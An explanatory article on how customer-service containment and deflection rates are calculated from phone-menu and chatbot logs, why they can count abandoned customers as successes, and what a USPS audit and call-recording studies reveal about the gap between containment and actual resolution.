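# Containment and deflection rates in customer service, and what they imply for counting tasks completed by AI agents

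## How customer service came to count the calls that never reached a person

Companies use containment and deflection rates to judge automated customer service (phone menus, chatbots and, lately, AI agents). The containment rate is the share of contacts entering an automated system that the system does not pass on to a human employee. A contact is one call or one chat, so a customer with a single problem may make several. The deflection rate is a looser estimate of how many contacts with employees never took place because customers used a help page, an app or other self-service. Both rates track how much paid labour the automation replaces. Companies often read them as measures of good service as well, although a customer who gave up can leave the same record as one who got an answer.

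### The path of a call

*Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003), a survey of research on how call centres run, uses a large airline as its example. A customer dials a toll-free number, and the telephone company connects the call to the airline's own switch. If every line is in use, the customer hears a busy signal. Otherwise the call usually goes first to an interactive voice response system (IVR), a computer that plays recorded or synthetic speech and accepts key presses or spoken words. The IVR plays a greeting and then a menu. A caller who wants to know whether a flight is on time presses 1, answers another prompt or two, hears the departure time and hangs up without having spoken to an employee.

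A caller who wants a person asks for one, and the IVR transfers the call. A second machine, the automatic call distributor, then searches for a free representative with the right skills, such as Spanish or international bookings. (Call centres call these employees "agents", which is easily confused with AI agents.) If nobody suitable is free, the caller waits and listens to music or advertisements. Some callers hang up. The rest reach a representative, who may settle the matter, pass the call to a colleague or fail to help. Many of those who hung up or weren't helped call again, so one problem can produce several calls.

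Many calls end in the menu, before any of this. The caller may have heard what she wanted, or she may have given up after hearing the same options three times. The line may also drop. *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit* (Peterson and Suhm, 2005), a patent on measuring what a phone menu saves, also describes time-outs, where the caller enters nothing for a set period and the system treats her as gone.

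A transferred call can still have saved the company some work. If the menu has taken the caller's account number and picked the right department, the representative has less left to do. Peterson and Suhm call this partial automation. It also takes up the caller's time. Gans and colleagues observe that callers can take 30 seconds on average to identify themselves to an IVR, in centres where the wait for a representative afterwards is often only a few seconds.

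### Why companies wanted fewer transfers

Representatives' salaries typically made up 60 to 70 percent of a call centre's operating costs, according to Gans and colleagues. Peterson and Suhm put staff costs higher still, at four or more times all other costs. ABC News' *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'* (2005) reported that a representative cost up to a dollar a minute in the United States and about 40 cents in India, while a computer cost less than 15 cents. At those rates, a five-minute call cost up to $5 with a representative in the United States and under 75 cents with a computer.

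Queues gave companies a second reason. Gans and colleagues use the example of a centre that receives 2,850 one-minute calls every half hour, enough to keep 95 people talking continuously. The centre has 100 people on the phones, so they are busy 95 percent of the time. Waits lengthen as that percentage rises, because calls arrive unevenly and almost nobody is free to answer a sudden burst. If the phone menu could complete a tenth of the calls, the rest would occupy 85 or 86 people. A manager could then keep all 100 and shorten waits, or keep 90 and leave them about as busy as before.

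When a company pays for its customers' calls, it also pays for the time they spend on hold. If an average of 40 callers are on hold day and night, at five cents a minute each, the hold time alone costs the company about $1 million a year.

A *Speech Technology* trade column, *Improving the Customer Experience with IVR Analytics*, calls the automated handling of calls the "number-one purpose" of an IVR. Customers also benefit when the system works, for example by being able to check a bank balance at midnight. But Wilpon (1994), writing from AT&T in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, distinguished new services that customers had chosen to use from automation that replaced a human attendant to cut costs. In the cost-cutting case, he wrote, the benefit generally goes to the company, and users "may not be sympathetic to technology failures".

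### From touch-tones to AI agents

The technology for answering calls by computer dates from the 1960s. In 1963 the Bell System introduced telephones whose keys send tones that computers could read. A year later IBM announced a machine that answered keyed enquiries aloud, stringing together words from a magnetic drum that held little more than a hundred. A Detroit bank was installing one in 1965 so that its tellers could look up accounts by phone. In 1973 the retailer Simpson-Sears let 2,000 customers in Toronto order from its catalogue by pressing keys.

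The growth of calling made this an everyday experience. American consumers were making 3 billion toll-free calls a year by the time of AT&T's break-up in 1984, according to Motherboard's *the history of the call center*. By 1998 AT&T's network alone carried about 104 million on an average business day, and Gans and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.55 million people working in American call centres in 1999. Companies had meanwhile eagerly adopted touch-tone menus.

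Speech recognition came early in countries where few telephones had keys. In Japan, where more than 80 percent of telephones still had a rotary dial in 1981, the telephone company NTT opened a banking service that year that recognised sixteen words: the ten digits and six commands. By the early 1990s it was handling over 360 million calls a year, though only about a quarter of customers chose to speak to it. AT&T's system for collect calls and similar calls recognised only five words. In trials, about one customer in five added other sounds or words to the command ("I want to make a collect call please"), which defeated the recognisers of the day, so AT&T's engineers built one that could pick a key word out of a sentence. Wilpon reports that it then automated about 95 percent of the calls "that were candidates for automation", which excludes the calls nobody expected the machine to handle.

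Later phone systems gradually let callers speak more freely. A tutorial from the International Engineering Consortium starts with "press or say one", moves on to a spoken choice between account information and rate information, and ends with systems that accept natural speech.

Companies also applied this measure to the text chatbots on their websites. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) lists the containment rate, also called the automation rate, among the industry's most common measures. It cites a case study by the consultancy Forrester Research in which a 25 percent containment rate saves one organisation more than $13 million over three years. Academic work on the measure is rarer, according to the paper, because most laboratory chatbots have no human staff to transfer a conversation to.

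The early chatbots mostly matched a customer's words to prepared answers. From about 2023, companies began to replace them with chatbots that compose their own replies using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. An AI agent also carries out tasks over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. In customer service, it might look up an order, check it against the returns policy and issue a refund. The phone menus that Gans and colleagues describe could already move money between a customer's bank accounts, but they only carried out the option the customer selected by pressing a key. An AI agent has to work out from a loose description what the customer wants and whether the company allows it.

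### Ways round the menu

Callers quickly learned that pressing zero often reached a person, and they did it often enough that the industry gave it a name, "zeroing out". Peterson and Suhm mention callers who pretended to be on a rotary telephone so that the system would stop asking them to press keys.

In 2005 Paul English, a co-founder of the travel search site Kayak, posted the IVR Cheat Sheet on his blog, a list of companies with the quickest known way past each one's phone menu. Udell (2016), in *customer service and human dignity*, reproduces some entries. The advice for American Express was "0 repeatedly". Bank of America's entry took several lines because its numbers had different shortcuts. Callers could press an asterisk on one, and say "operator" or "associate" at any point in the menu on another. English gives two motives in *GetHuman Founding Story*. He was paying a telephone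 company $100 a month and could not get a human on the phone. He was also helping to look after his father, who had early Alzheimer's disease. His father mistook the recorded voice for a person and did not understand why it could not understand him.

The list spread fast. *Like a Circle in a Spiral* (Bailor, 2006) reports that CBS News counted more than a million downloads, and that English moved the list to its own volunteer-run site, gethuman.com, in February 2006. Reporters tried the tricks themselves. *How to outsmart automated phone systems* (The Seattle Times, 2005) describes more than two and a half hours spent on hold. Southwest Airlines answered in 20 seconds, but United Airlines took sixteen and a half minutes even with the shortcuts, so part of what callers resented was the queue behind the menu, which no shortcut could remove. English told NPR (2005) that he hoped companies would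 notice how much effort people put into getting round their systems and simplify them.

A million downloads show that many people were irritated, but little about how the average caller felt. *What's wrong with IVR self‐service* (Dean, 2008) surveyed a sample balanced by sex and age. Respondents strongly preferred a human operator and believed that companies had installed IVRs more for their own benefit than for customers'. Yet their satisfaction with an IVR depended mainly on how fast it completed the transaction. This suggests that people put up with automation that finishes the job, which fits the history better than a plain dislike of machines would.

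*From Foe to Friend* (Read, 2011), a trade article, describes zero-outs, where callers press zero to reach a person, as an expense that reduced the savings from automation. It also mentions firms that advertised having no phone menu. Callers who press zero are recorded as transfers, but those who give up without asking for a person are harder to detect.

### What the record holds

A transfer, then, is the passing of a contact from the automated system to a representative, and a contained contact is one without a transfer. Abandonment means that the customer left before the automated steps, or the wait for a representative, had finished. Resolution means that the customer's problem is in fact solved, whatever the system recorded. Containment describes the route a call took and resolution describes its result, and the two can come apart in either direction:

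| What happened | Contained? | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| The caller hears her balance and hangs up | Yes | Yes |
| The caller cannot find the right option and hangs up | Yes, if the company counts every call without a transfer | No |
| The caller presses zero and a representative fixes the problem | No | Yes |
| The caller presses zero and the representative cannot help | No | No |

Deflection is harder to measure because it concerns calls that nobody made. A customer who reads a help page and does not phone may have found the answer or decided the matter was not worth the trouble.

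The simplest phone-menu log shows where the caller left the menu and whether she hung up or went through to a representative. Peterson, Suhm and colleagues, in *System and method for assessing a call center*, a companion patent filed in 2002, complain that the usual phone-menu (IVR) reports counted any call ending in the menu as "resolved", whether or not the caller had learned anything useful. The practice continued after the touch-tone era. Interactions, which sells automated phone systems and so has a reason to criticize its rivals' numbers, writes that it often meets businesses that count abandoned calls as contained.

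Other reports in the call centre did little to correct this. The standard half-hourly report that Gans and colleagues reproduce has a column for abandoned calls, but it counts only calls that reached the distributor, so it omits anyone who quit in the menu. Supervisors listened to a random sample of calls to check whether problems had been solved, but they sampled only calls that representatives handled. Gans and colleagues write that at many banks roughly 80 percent of calls are "fully self-served" in the IVR, but they do not say how anyone knew that those callers had been served.

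Peterson and Suhm recorded calls from beginning to end and used the recordings to work out what each caller had obtained before leaving the menu. In one set of 3,636 calls, the menu fully handled 2 percent. Another 18.7 percent of callers hung up without getting anything useful, but the usual reports would have counted those calls as resolved too.

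## How a contact comes to be counted as contained or deflected

Containment rates are calculated from call logs. In the method that Peterson and Suhm describe, the phone menu's software writes an entry whenever a call reaches a significant point, such as a menu, a request for an account number or a balance read aloud. A caller who checks her balance might leave five entries: greeting, main menu, account number accepted, balance read out, caller disconnected. A caller who gives up might leave three: greeting, main menu, caller disconnected.

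Peterson and Suhm sort these calls by result, using a lookup table of the menu points that indicate a finished task. A caller who reached the balance readout counts as served. A caller who hung up without any useful information, or while on hold for a representative, counts as having abandoned the call. This is still an inference, since the first caller may have wanted to know why her balance was so low, but it is based on what happened during the call.

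To calculate a containment rate, the reporting software counts the calls that entered the menu, subtracts the ones that went on to a representative and divides the remainder by the total. Genesys' *Weekly Self Service Containment Dashboard* (2025), the manual for one such report, defines contained interactions as those that began in self-service and "were concluded without entering Assisted-Service". This definition covers every ending except a transfer, so hang-ups, dropped lines and time-outs also count as contained.

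The detail behind a containment rate is often available, but a manager who receives only the rate does not see it. NICE's *Containment Insights* describes call-centre software that shows why each journey through the menu ended and the last two events before the customer left. The software also ranks up to 500 common paths from the previous 90 days.

### The utilization formula

ICMI's *IVR Myths Busted*, an article from a training and publishing organisation for call centres, sets out to give the industry one standard calculation. Its writer, Donny Jackson, was an executive at USAN, which sells phone menus. He argues that vendors like having several formulas because they can choose whichever flatters their product. He calls his measure utilization, but it is containment under another name:

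Transfer rate = (total transfers ÷ total calls) × 100

Utilization rate = 100 − transfer rate

If 200 calls reach the menu and 50 go on to a representative, the transfer rate is 25 percent and the utilization rate is 75 percent.

Jackson then makes an adjustment. Some callers press zero for a person, and the system gives up on others after too many errors or too long a silence. But companies also send some callers to representatives on purpose, such as people who might buy something or whose accounts carry a fraud warning. Jackson calls these transfers "business initiated" and subtracts them, while keeping the calls in the total:

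Transfer rate = ((total transfers − business-initiated transfers) ÷ total calls) × 100

If 20 of the 50 transfers in his example followed a business rule, the transfer rate would fall to 15 percent and utilization would rise to 85 percent.

The reasoning is partly fair, because the menu did what the company wanted, but Jackson's category also includes callers who choose a menu option that the company never automated. A company that leaves address changes to its staff would get credit for each one it passed to them, and a menu that sent all its callers to a person by rule would score 100 percent. The adjusted formula therefore doesn't even measure how many calls the representatives were spared, which the plain formula does.

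### One hundred callers, counted six ways

Elsewhere in the article, Jackson mentions 100 callers who tried to move money between accounts in the phone menu. Fifty succeeded, 25 hung up and 25 went to a representative. He uses the example to warn managers against vague reports, since these totals don't show the step where people got stuck. He doesn't calculate a rate, but his formula would give 75 percent, although only half of the callers moved their money.

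Other ways of counting the same people give different figures. Three of the rows below depend on assumptions that are not in the article. Two assume that five of the 25 hang-ups came within seconds, and the last assumes that ten of the 25 transfers followed a business rule.

| Treatment of the 100 callers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone without a transfer is a success | 75 ÷ 100 | 75% |
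| Hang-ups stay in the total but are not successes | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Hang-ups leave the count altogether | 50 ÷ 75 | 67% |
| Five very short calls leave the count, and the other hang-ups are successes | 70 ÷ 95 | 74% |
| Five very short calls leave the count, and the other hang-ups are failures | 50 ÷ 95 | 53% |
| Ten business-initiated transfers count as successes | 85 ÷ 100 | 85% |

Counting every hang-up as a failure works in this example because a completed payment leaves its own record. With balance enquiries, it would count successful calls as failures, because people hang up as soon as they hear their balance.

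Leaving hang-ups out of both the numerator and the denominator, on the grounds that their result is unclear, gives a rate of 67 percent. That rate would be right for all 100 callers only if two-thirds of those who hung up had also moved their money, and in Jackson's example none of them did.

One can argue for excluding very short calls, because someone who hangs up during the greeting may have dialled a wrong number and never tried to use the menu. In an illustrative set of 4,319 calls from Peterson and Suhm, 234 callers, or 5.4 percent, hang up at that point. Removing five such calls lowers the rate from 75 to 74 percent under Jackson's formula, which counts them as successes, and raises it from 50 to 53 percent under the strict count, which counts them as failures.

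Companies also have to decide which calls to include in the total. *IVR/VRU Containment Rate*, from the benchmark seller OpsDog, counts a call as a success only if the customer completed what she wanted to do, which is a stricter test than Jackson's. But it defines the total once as all incoming calls and once as only the calls that went through the phone menu. If another 25 customers had reached representatives on a direct number, Jackson's 50 successes would be 50 percent of the menu's calls but 40 percent of all calls.

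Jackson describes two ways to raise the rate without reducing the number of calls representatives take. A call centre can count customers who hang up during the "please hold" message as "satisfied" instead of "transferred". Suppose 25 of 100 callers are being transferred to a representative and ten of them hang up during the message. Counting those ten as satisfied would raise the rate from 75 to 85 percent, even though they had asked for a person or the menu had not helped them. The centre can also count people who call while it is closed for a holiday or bad weather as satisfied. Adding 25 such calls to the original 100 would raise the rate from 75 to 80 percent.

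He proposes a report that shows every prompt where callers hung up or left for a representative. This would help, but his formula partly repeats the fault he criticises, because it counts a caller who hangs up during the hold message against the menu and one who hangs up ten seconds earlier in its favour.

The industry did not settle on his standard. Tellme's *Measuring IVR Performance*, a white paper from another phone-menu vendor, calls containment an indirect measure and blames conflicting recommendations for the lack of an agreed measure. The conversations counted as contained also may not match the definition. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* defines a contained conversation as one in which the customer solved their problem without a transfer, but then warns that a high rate can include customers who left without an answer, went round in circles or asked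 for help in words the chatbot didn't understand. Calabrio sells a rival score, so it has a motive to find fault, but counting every conversation that wasn't transferred does include these failures.

### How chat platforms interpret silence

Unlike a phone call, a chat often has no obvious end, because the customer may close the window or leave it open and stop replying. The platform needs one rule for when a session is over and another for how to interpret the customer's silence.

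Microsoft's *Bot dashboard*, part of the manual for its customer-service software, defines when a session starts and ends. A session ends when the customer ends the chat or when nothing has happened for 30 minutes. A new session also begins with the next message after a session has run past 60 minutes, or with the 101st turn. A change of subject can also start a new session within the same conversation. Suppose a customer asks about a return and then an exchange, and the chatbot completes the return but passes the exchange to a representative. Microsoft's session count would show one success out of two, while its conversation count would show one transfer and no success.

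Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* explains how Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building chatbots and AI agents, classifies sessions in which the customer stops responding. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer agrees that the conversation was a success, and "implied" if the software concludes that it was without her confirmation. In classic mode, a resolution is implied if the chatbot reaches its closing step, which asks the customer to confirm, and she lets the session time out. In generative AI mode, a session that times out counts as an implied resolution if the AI agent was not waiting for anything from the customer, and as abandoned if it was.

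The result can therefore depend on whether the customer or the AI agent was due to write next. If the agent gives a wrong answer and asks nothing further, and the customer leaves dissatisfied, the session can count as an implied resolution. If the agent had ended by asking for her order number, the same departure would count as abandonment. Microsoft's detailed view separates implied resolutions from confirmed ones, so a manager can see how many were inferred from the customer's silence. Developers can also have a tool set the outcome, including "confirmed".

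Deflection is simpler on the Microsoft dashboard, which counts a conversation as deflected if the chatbot resolves it or the customer abandons it midway. Deflected and escalated conversations add up to the total. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Bot dashboard* described deflected conversations as ones that the AI agent had resolved without escalation, and did not mention abandonment in that description. Microsoft may have changed the count or only corrected the description. If it only corrected the description, the figure managers had been reading already included customers who gave up, although the description didn't say so.

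BoldDesk, a smaller vendor of support software, puts the same choice into a formula:

Deflection rate = ((conversations the AI handled + conversations customers abandoned with the AI) ÷ total conversations) × 100

BoldDesk tells users that a higher rate typically suggests self-service is working. Its dashboard also shows an estimate of "Human Hours Saved". Abandoned chats may well save staff time, so both figures can rise even if no more customers get an answer.

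The denominator varies even within one product. Microsoft calculates the resolution rate at the top of its dashboard from all sessions, but in the view of a single chatbot it uses only "engaged" sessions, roughly those that got past the opening. With 1,000 sessions, 600 of them engaged and 300 resolved, the first method gives 30 percent and the second 50 percent.

Platforms also differ in how they count visitors who never reply. Calabrio counts a conversation only if the customer sends at least one message, according to its *Bot Analytics glossary*, and some of its measures leave out conversations in which the software could not identify a topic. The chatbot company Kore.ai's *Conversations Dashboard* page says that if a chatbot sends several welcome messages and the visitor ignores them all, the platform counts a contained session and adds it to the self-service total. A chat window that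 opens automatically on a busy website could add many such sessions. Kore.ai otherwise counts people who left without completing a task separately, as "drop-offs".

Other large platforms also let companies count people who gave up separately from people who got help. AWS's *AnalyticsSessionMetric* lists separate counts for chatbot sessions that succeeded, failed or were abandoned by the user. Google Cloud's *Analytics* has a category called "Other" for someone who types "Hi" and immediately closes the chat. Google Cloud's *Virtual agent dashboards* separates resolved contacts from abandoned ones, and planned transfers from those made because the automated system could not handle the request. Microsoft also distinguishes planned transfers, such as when a business rule sends a payment above $25,000 to a person, but still counts those sessions as escalated.

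The rules for counting sessions can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. *Digital Bot Sessions Self Served Confusion* (VanWie, 2024) describes the Genesys chatbots used by the City of Mesa, Arizona. The dashboard showed about 25 percent of sessions as self-served, but VanWie read all the transcripts from a period and put the figure at 75 to 80 percent. Most customers had clicked a button for a common question, read the answer and left, and Genesys appeared to count a session as self-served only if the customer had typed a question. The higher figure is one employee's reading of one city's chats, and the self-served measure is different from the Genesys containment rate.

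### Estimating calls that nobody made

Microsoft and BoldDesk use "deflection" for chats that took place. In its stricter sense, the word refers to contacts with staff that never happened, which logs cannot record. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, describes deflection as the number of assisted cases prevented, and points out that a company then has to know whether each customer solved her problem and whether she would otherwise have asked for help. Even so, the share of companies reporting on deflection grew from 36 percent in 2018 to 67 percent in 2022, according to Salesforce surveys cited by Calabrio.

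Helpfeel's *Deflection Rate*, a vendor's glossary entry, gives the most common formula. A ticket here is a request for help from staff.

Deflection rate = (help-centre visits with no ticket created ÷ total visits) × 100

Suppose a help centre receives 1,000 visits in a week, each from a different person, and 100 of those people then open a ticket. The formula gives 90 percent, or 900 contacts prevented. It assumes that all 900 found an answer and that all 900 would otherwise have contacted the company. Salesforce's two conditions lead to a different calculation:

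Contacts prevented by an answer = visits × share who solved the problem × share of those who would otherwise have asked for help

If 60 percent of the 1,000 visitors solved their problem, and a quarter of those would otherwise have called, the help centre prevented 150 calls. At $5 a call, it saved $750, while the usual formula would credit it with $4,500. The company can count visits and ask people whether they found what they needed. The share who would otherwise have called is much harder to establish, because it depends on what people would have done without the page. Salesforce suggests counting cases where a customer was already trying to contact staff when the company showed her an article. That makes her intention fairly clear, but it leaves out everyone who went to the help page first.

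The Consortium for Service Innovation, an association of companies that run customer support, has warned about both assumptions. Its *Measuring Self-Service Success* notes that customers who solve a problem themselves do not always intend to open a case if they fail. The Consortium's *Self Service Measures* therefore distinguishes all the demand that self-service satisfied from the part that would otherwise have reached staff. Its *Measures Spreadsheet* still rates the share of visits without a request for help as a "good" measure, but notes that it ignores the significant percentage of problems that people abandon. Some companies correct for this with an assumed abandonment rate. The spreadsheet rates a survey question about success as better, and analysis of click patterns as best, though the Consortium was still looking for examples of what such analysis would involve.

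Any formula based on the absence of a ticket also needs a time limit. ServiceNow, which sells help desk software, counts a chatbot conversation as a "potential deflection" if no case follows within a set window. *Apportioning Knowledge Article deflection success by category* (2024), a customer's post on the company's user forum, describes using 24 hours. Anyone who viewed a help article and did not report a problem within that time counted as one deflection, so a person who tried the advice overnight and called 25 hours later would count as a success. The customer had recently added AI search to its chatbot, which showed articles to more people, and the deflection count rose sharply. The team expected calls to the IT helpdesk to fall as a result, but could not find an overall reduction. A single forum post can't establish why, but many of the new readers may never have intended to call, in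 which case showing them an article raised the count without reducing the helpdesk's workload.

Zendesk, another maker of support software, suggests a ratio that it also calls the ticket deflection ratio: the number of user sessions in a company's help centre divided by the number of users with tickets. With 4,000 sessions and 1,000 such users, the ratio is 4:1. Because it compares sessions with users, a customer who visits three times without finding the answer and then opens a ticket adds three to the top and one to the bottom. The ratio also improves with visits from people who, as Zendesk notes, arrive by accident or leave after one page because they dislike what they see.

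Helpfeel lists two other methods, which can give different results from its most common one. One divides all tickets by all help-centre visits and subtracts the result from 100 percent. If the 1,000 visitors in the earlier example opened 100 tickets, and people who had never visited the help centre opened another 200, this method gives 70 percent, while the most common one gives 90. Baca (2022), in *Recommendations for Improved Self-Service Success and Deflection Measurements and Results*, found many such methods in use, with varying results, and proposed a standard that reports success separately from deflection.

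The remaining method compares tickets before and after a change:

Deflection rate = ((baseline tickets − current tickets) ÷ baseline tickets) × 100

This measure comes closest to what a finance department wants to know, because it starts from the work that reached staff. It would have shown the IT team with the rising deflection count that its helpdesk was no less busy. But it attributes any fall in tickets to self-service, whatever the cause. If tickets drop from 1,000 to 800 after a company launches a new help centre, the formula gives a deflection rate of 20 percent, even if the company lost a fifth of its customers in the same months.

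## How many contained customers were helped

The US Postal Service's customer line, 1-800-ASK-USPS, took more than 90 million calls in fiscal year 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020), compared with about 100 million for the Internal Revenue Service. The Postal Service judged its phone menu by the containment rate and a survey of callers. *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), a white paper by the service's own watchdog, the USPS Office of Inspector General, examined both measures. It is unusually detailed about what a large organisation knew of the callers it had contained.

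### What the Postal Service counted

The service had used a phone menu since 1996 and overhauled it in 2015, when calls were rising and satisfaction was falling. It wanted to improve callers' experience and have fewer callers reach representatives, which would cut costs and shorten the queue. In fiscal 2018, the new menu contained 62 percent of more than 72 million calls. From October 2020 to May 2021, it contained 78 percent, below its target of 80 percent.

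The service counted every call without a transfer as successfully contained, even if the caller had hung up before getting any help. It tracked people who gave up while waiting for a representative, but not those who gave up in the menu. The inspector general concluded that the service was overstating its containment rate. The 78 percent figure was correct under the usual definition of containment, but the service was overstating its successes, and the auditors did not estimate by how much.

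Its records did distinguish callers who stayed on the line for a recorded thank-you message from those who hung up before it. Most contained calls ended before the message, but the records did not show why. A caller may hang up early because she has learned that her parcel is coming tomorrow, or because she has repeatedly reached the wrong menu.

The rates for different kinds of call give more to go on:

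| Type of call | Contained, October 2020 to May 2021 |
|---|---|
| General inquiries | 93% |
| Passports | 91% |
| Finding a post office | 90% |
| Package tracking | 72% |
| International tracking | 63% |
| Redelivery | 62% |
| Holding mail | 60% |
| Change of address | 56% |
| Matters for specialists | Often below 5% |

The auditors took this to mean that the menu worked best when it only gave out information. That is plausible for calls about post office opening hours, but less so for the top two rows. The system starts every call as a general inquiry and reclassifies it according to what the caller selects. Someone who hangs up before selecting anything would remain a general inquiry and count as contained. General inquiries were nearly half of all calls, and 93 percent of them were contained, so they made up more than half of all contained calls.

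The 91 percent rate for passport calls is doubtful for another reason. The menu could help callers find a post office that accepts passport applications, but it could not handle other passport questions on its own. Nearly everyone who called about passports may have wanted a location, but the rate would be the same if many of them wanted something else and gave up.

The lowest rates are easier to interpret. Some callers needed postal inspectors or the accounting help desk, and the auditors credited the menu for transferring them to someone more likely to solve the problem.

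Containment rose most for package tracking, from 48 percent in fiscal 2018 to 72 percent. The service had worked on the tracking menu in 2019, when it was still transferring many tracking calls. The pandemic then delayed parcels and led to more calls about them, and overall containment rose by 10 percentage points between March and May 2020. The auditors credit the improved menu with handling many of these calls, though their figures don't separate the menu's effect from the pandemic's.

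### Who answered the survey

The Postal Service offered its survey to callers who had completed a path through the menu. *Dialing Up Customer Service at USPS*, a blog post from the inspector general's office, describes them as people who stayed on the line at the end of the call. About 694,000 completed the survey in fiscal 2020, fewer than one per hundred calls. Of these, 57 percent were very or mostly satisfied, up from 44 percent the year before. But 26 percent were very dissatisfied, 20 percent found the menu very complex, and nearly 40 percent had not resolved their issue within the menu.

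Four in ten of the 694,000 people, roughly a quarter of a million, reached the end of the menu without a solution. The survey therefore shows that completing a path doesn't prove a caller was helped. But it is a poor guide to contained callers in general, because people who hung up never received it. Leaving out those who hung up in anger would make the results too favourable. The results would also be too harsh to the extent that the survey missed people who hung up content with a delivery date, and people with a complaint may have been readier to stay and answer questions. Nobody knows which error was larger.

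The improvement between the two years is better evidence than the level in either, because the service asked callers the same question at the same point in both years. More respondents also said the menu was easy to use, and fewer had called several times about one matter. The menu therefore probably improved for people who stayed to the end. Satisfaction scores from fiscal 2018 aren't comparable because the service changed the scale that year.

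The service had a target for containment but none for satisfaction with the menu alone. Its satisfaction target was for a score that combined the menu survey with a survey of people who had spoken to representatives. Until 2020 the menu survey carried 75 percent of the weight. From fiscal 2021 the service pooled the raw answers, which gave more weight to the representatives' survey, where scores were higher. The fiscal 2020 answers, which had scored 60.03, would have scored 61.90 under the new method. The target for fiscal 2021 was 60.03, so the change of method alone would have been enough to beat it.

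The inspector general recommended that the service report two separate rates, one for complete, contained calls and one for incomplete, abandoned calls. Management agreed and promised to work with the menu's supplier on reports showing the "utilization" of the system, in five phases ending on 31 December 2022. Jackson had used the same word for plain containment in his industry formula, so a report on utilization could fall short of what the auditors had asked for, but they accepted the plan. In March 2026 the inspector general's website still listed the recommendation as open. The page may be out of date, so it doesn't prove that the service never built the reports.

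### What a call log can establish

The uncertainty in a containment rate can be written down. Let *C* be the containment rate, and let *r* be the share of contained calls in which the caller's problem was solved. Then:

Share of all calls solved by the menu alone = *C* × *r*

We can calculate *C* from a log of transfers, but not *r*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the Postal Service in early fiscal 2021, this means the menu alone solved somewhere between 0 and 78 percent of calls. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out requires evidence from outside the log.

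The same applies to a trend. In fiscal 2018 the range was 0 to 62 percent, entirely within the later range. Suppose the menu solved 80 percent of contained calls in 2018 and 60 percent in 2021. The share of all calls it solved would have fallen from about 50 percent to 47 percent, even though containment rose by 16 points. In general, if *r* fell by more than about a fifth over those years, the menu solved a smaller share of calls at the end than at the start. The survey suggests that a fall that large is unlikely among people who stayed on the line, but there is no evidence either way for everyone else.

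Outside evidence narrows the range from both ends. Let *S* be the share of all calls in which the menu is known to have solved the problem, and *F* the share that were contained but are known to have failed:

*S* ≤ share solved by the menu alone ≤ *C* − *F*

In Jackson's example, 100 callers try to move money, and the bank's records would show the outcome in every case. *C* is 75 percent, *S* is 50 percent and *F* is 25 percent, so the range narrows to a single value, 50 percent.

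The postal survey barely changes the range because, taken strictly, it establishes the result only for the 694,000 people who answered. Around 420,000 of them had their issue resolved, which is about half of one percent of the year's calls.

Estimating the menu's success rate requires assuming that survey respondents resemble other callers. Suppose that the menu contains 78 of every 100 calls, and that 35 of those callers stay for the thank-you message while 43 hang up before it. This split is assumed, because the auditors reported only that the early hang-ups were a majority. If the survey's rate of roughly 60 percent holds for all 35 who stayed, the menu solved about 21 of their problems. The other 43 calls could all be successes or all failures, so the menu would have solved between 21 and 64 percent of all calls.

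That range is narrower than 0 to 78 percent, but still too wide to tell a good menu from a bad one. Applying the 60 percent to every contained call would give a single figure of 47 percent. But it would assume that the people who hung up early fared as well as those who stayed, which is what the service needed to find out.

### Listening to the whole call

Two decades earlier, researchers at the technology research company BBN and the telephone company Verizon had developed a way to find out more. Suhm and Peterson (2001), in *Evaluating commercial touch-tone and speech-enabled telephone voice user interfaces*, used a single measure to compare phone menus. They followed it with *A Data-Driven Methodology for Evaluating and Optimizing Call Center IVRs* (2002). The patents they filed in 2002 describe the procedure step by step.

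Special hardware records a call from the greeting to the final hang-up, including any conversation with a representative. Software then identifies the key tones and recorded prompts and works out which path through the menu fits both. If it detects a message such as "please wait for the next customer service representative", it logs a transfer. Otherwise, it assumes the caller hung up. People listen to the part of the call after the menu and note why the customer called, what the representative did and whether the problem was solved.

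Peterson and Suhm also describe a cheaper version, in which an analyst listens to a few hundred calls and records on a coding sheet each menu choice, the point where the call ended, anything the menu completed, and anything a representative did that the menu could have done. The analyst hears the caller throughout, including remarks made while the menu is playing, which can reveal what the caller wanted.

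The method works best on calls that reach a person. If a caller goes through the same menu several times and then asks a representative for a balance that the menu could have read out, the analyst knows what she wanted and that the menu failed to provide it. A contained call has no such conversation, so the recording shows whether the caller heard a balance or made a payment, but often not whether that was why she called. Peterson and Suhm therefore suggest surveying a sample of callers who used only the menu, and updating the results when necessary. They think a few hundred callers would be enough. Without the survey, the recordings identify callers who left with nothing, which sets an upper limit on successes, but don't always show whether the others got what they wanted.

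The 3,636 calls described earlier show how much coding can narrow the range. They come from what the patent calls a hypothetical call centre, so they illustrate the method and are not a finding about real customers. If all the callers who got nothing useful (18.7 percent) hung up in the menu, an ordinary log would count them as contained, along with the 2 percent of calls that the menu fully handled. The containment rate would be 20.7 percent, and the share of calls the menu solved could be anything up to that figure. Coding the calls puts that share at about 2 percent, which would mean that roughly nine in ten contained calls were failures.

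Peterson and Suhm then convert the results into representatives' time. They sort calls into profiles according to which tasks the menu completed, such as taking an account number, choosing the right department or giving out information. Each task has a value in seconds, equal to the time a representative would have spent on it:

Average time saved per call = sum over all profiles of (share of calls with that profile × seconds saved in that profile)

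For example, a caller who enters her account number saves a representative 15 seconds. If she also hears useful information before the menu transfers her, she saves 55 seconds in total. One percent of the hypothetical calls do both, so these calls add a little over half a second to the average saving. Calls sent to the wrong department reduce the average, because the first representative has to discover the mistake and transfer the caller.

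The menu saved an average of 13.4 seconds per call across all 3,636 calls. If each fully automated call saved 55 seconds, those calls would account for only about one second of that average. Most of the savings came from partly automating calls that went on to a representative, and a containment rate doesn't count those savings.

Unlike containment, the measure also gives no credit for callers who give up without getting anything done. Their hang-ups save a representative's time too, but Peterson and Suhm count a saving only when the menu "successfully performs tasks that otherwise would be performed by an agent". This removes the main fault of containment while keeping the link to costs that managers care about. In another of their examples, a redesign raises the average saving from 17 seconds per call to 26. With 15 million calls a year and representatives costing 52 cents a minute, the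 extra nine seconds are worth more than $1 million annually.

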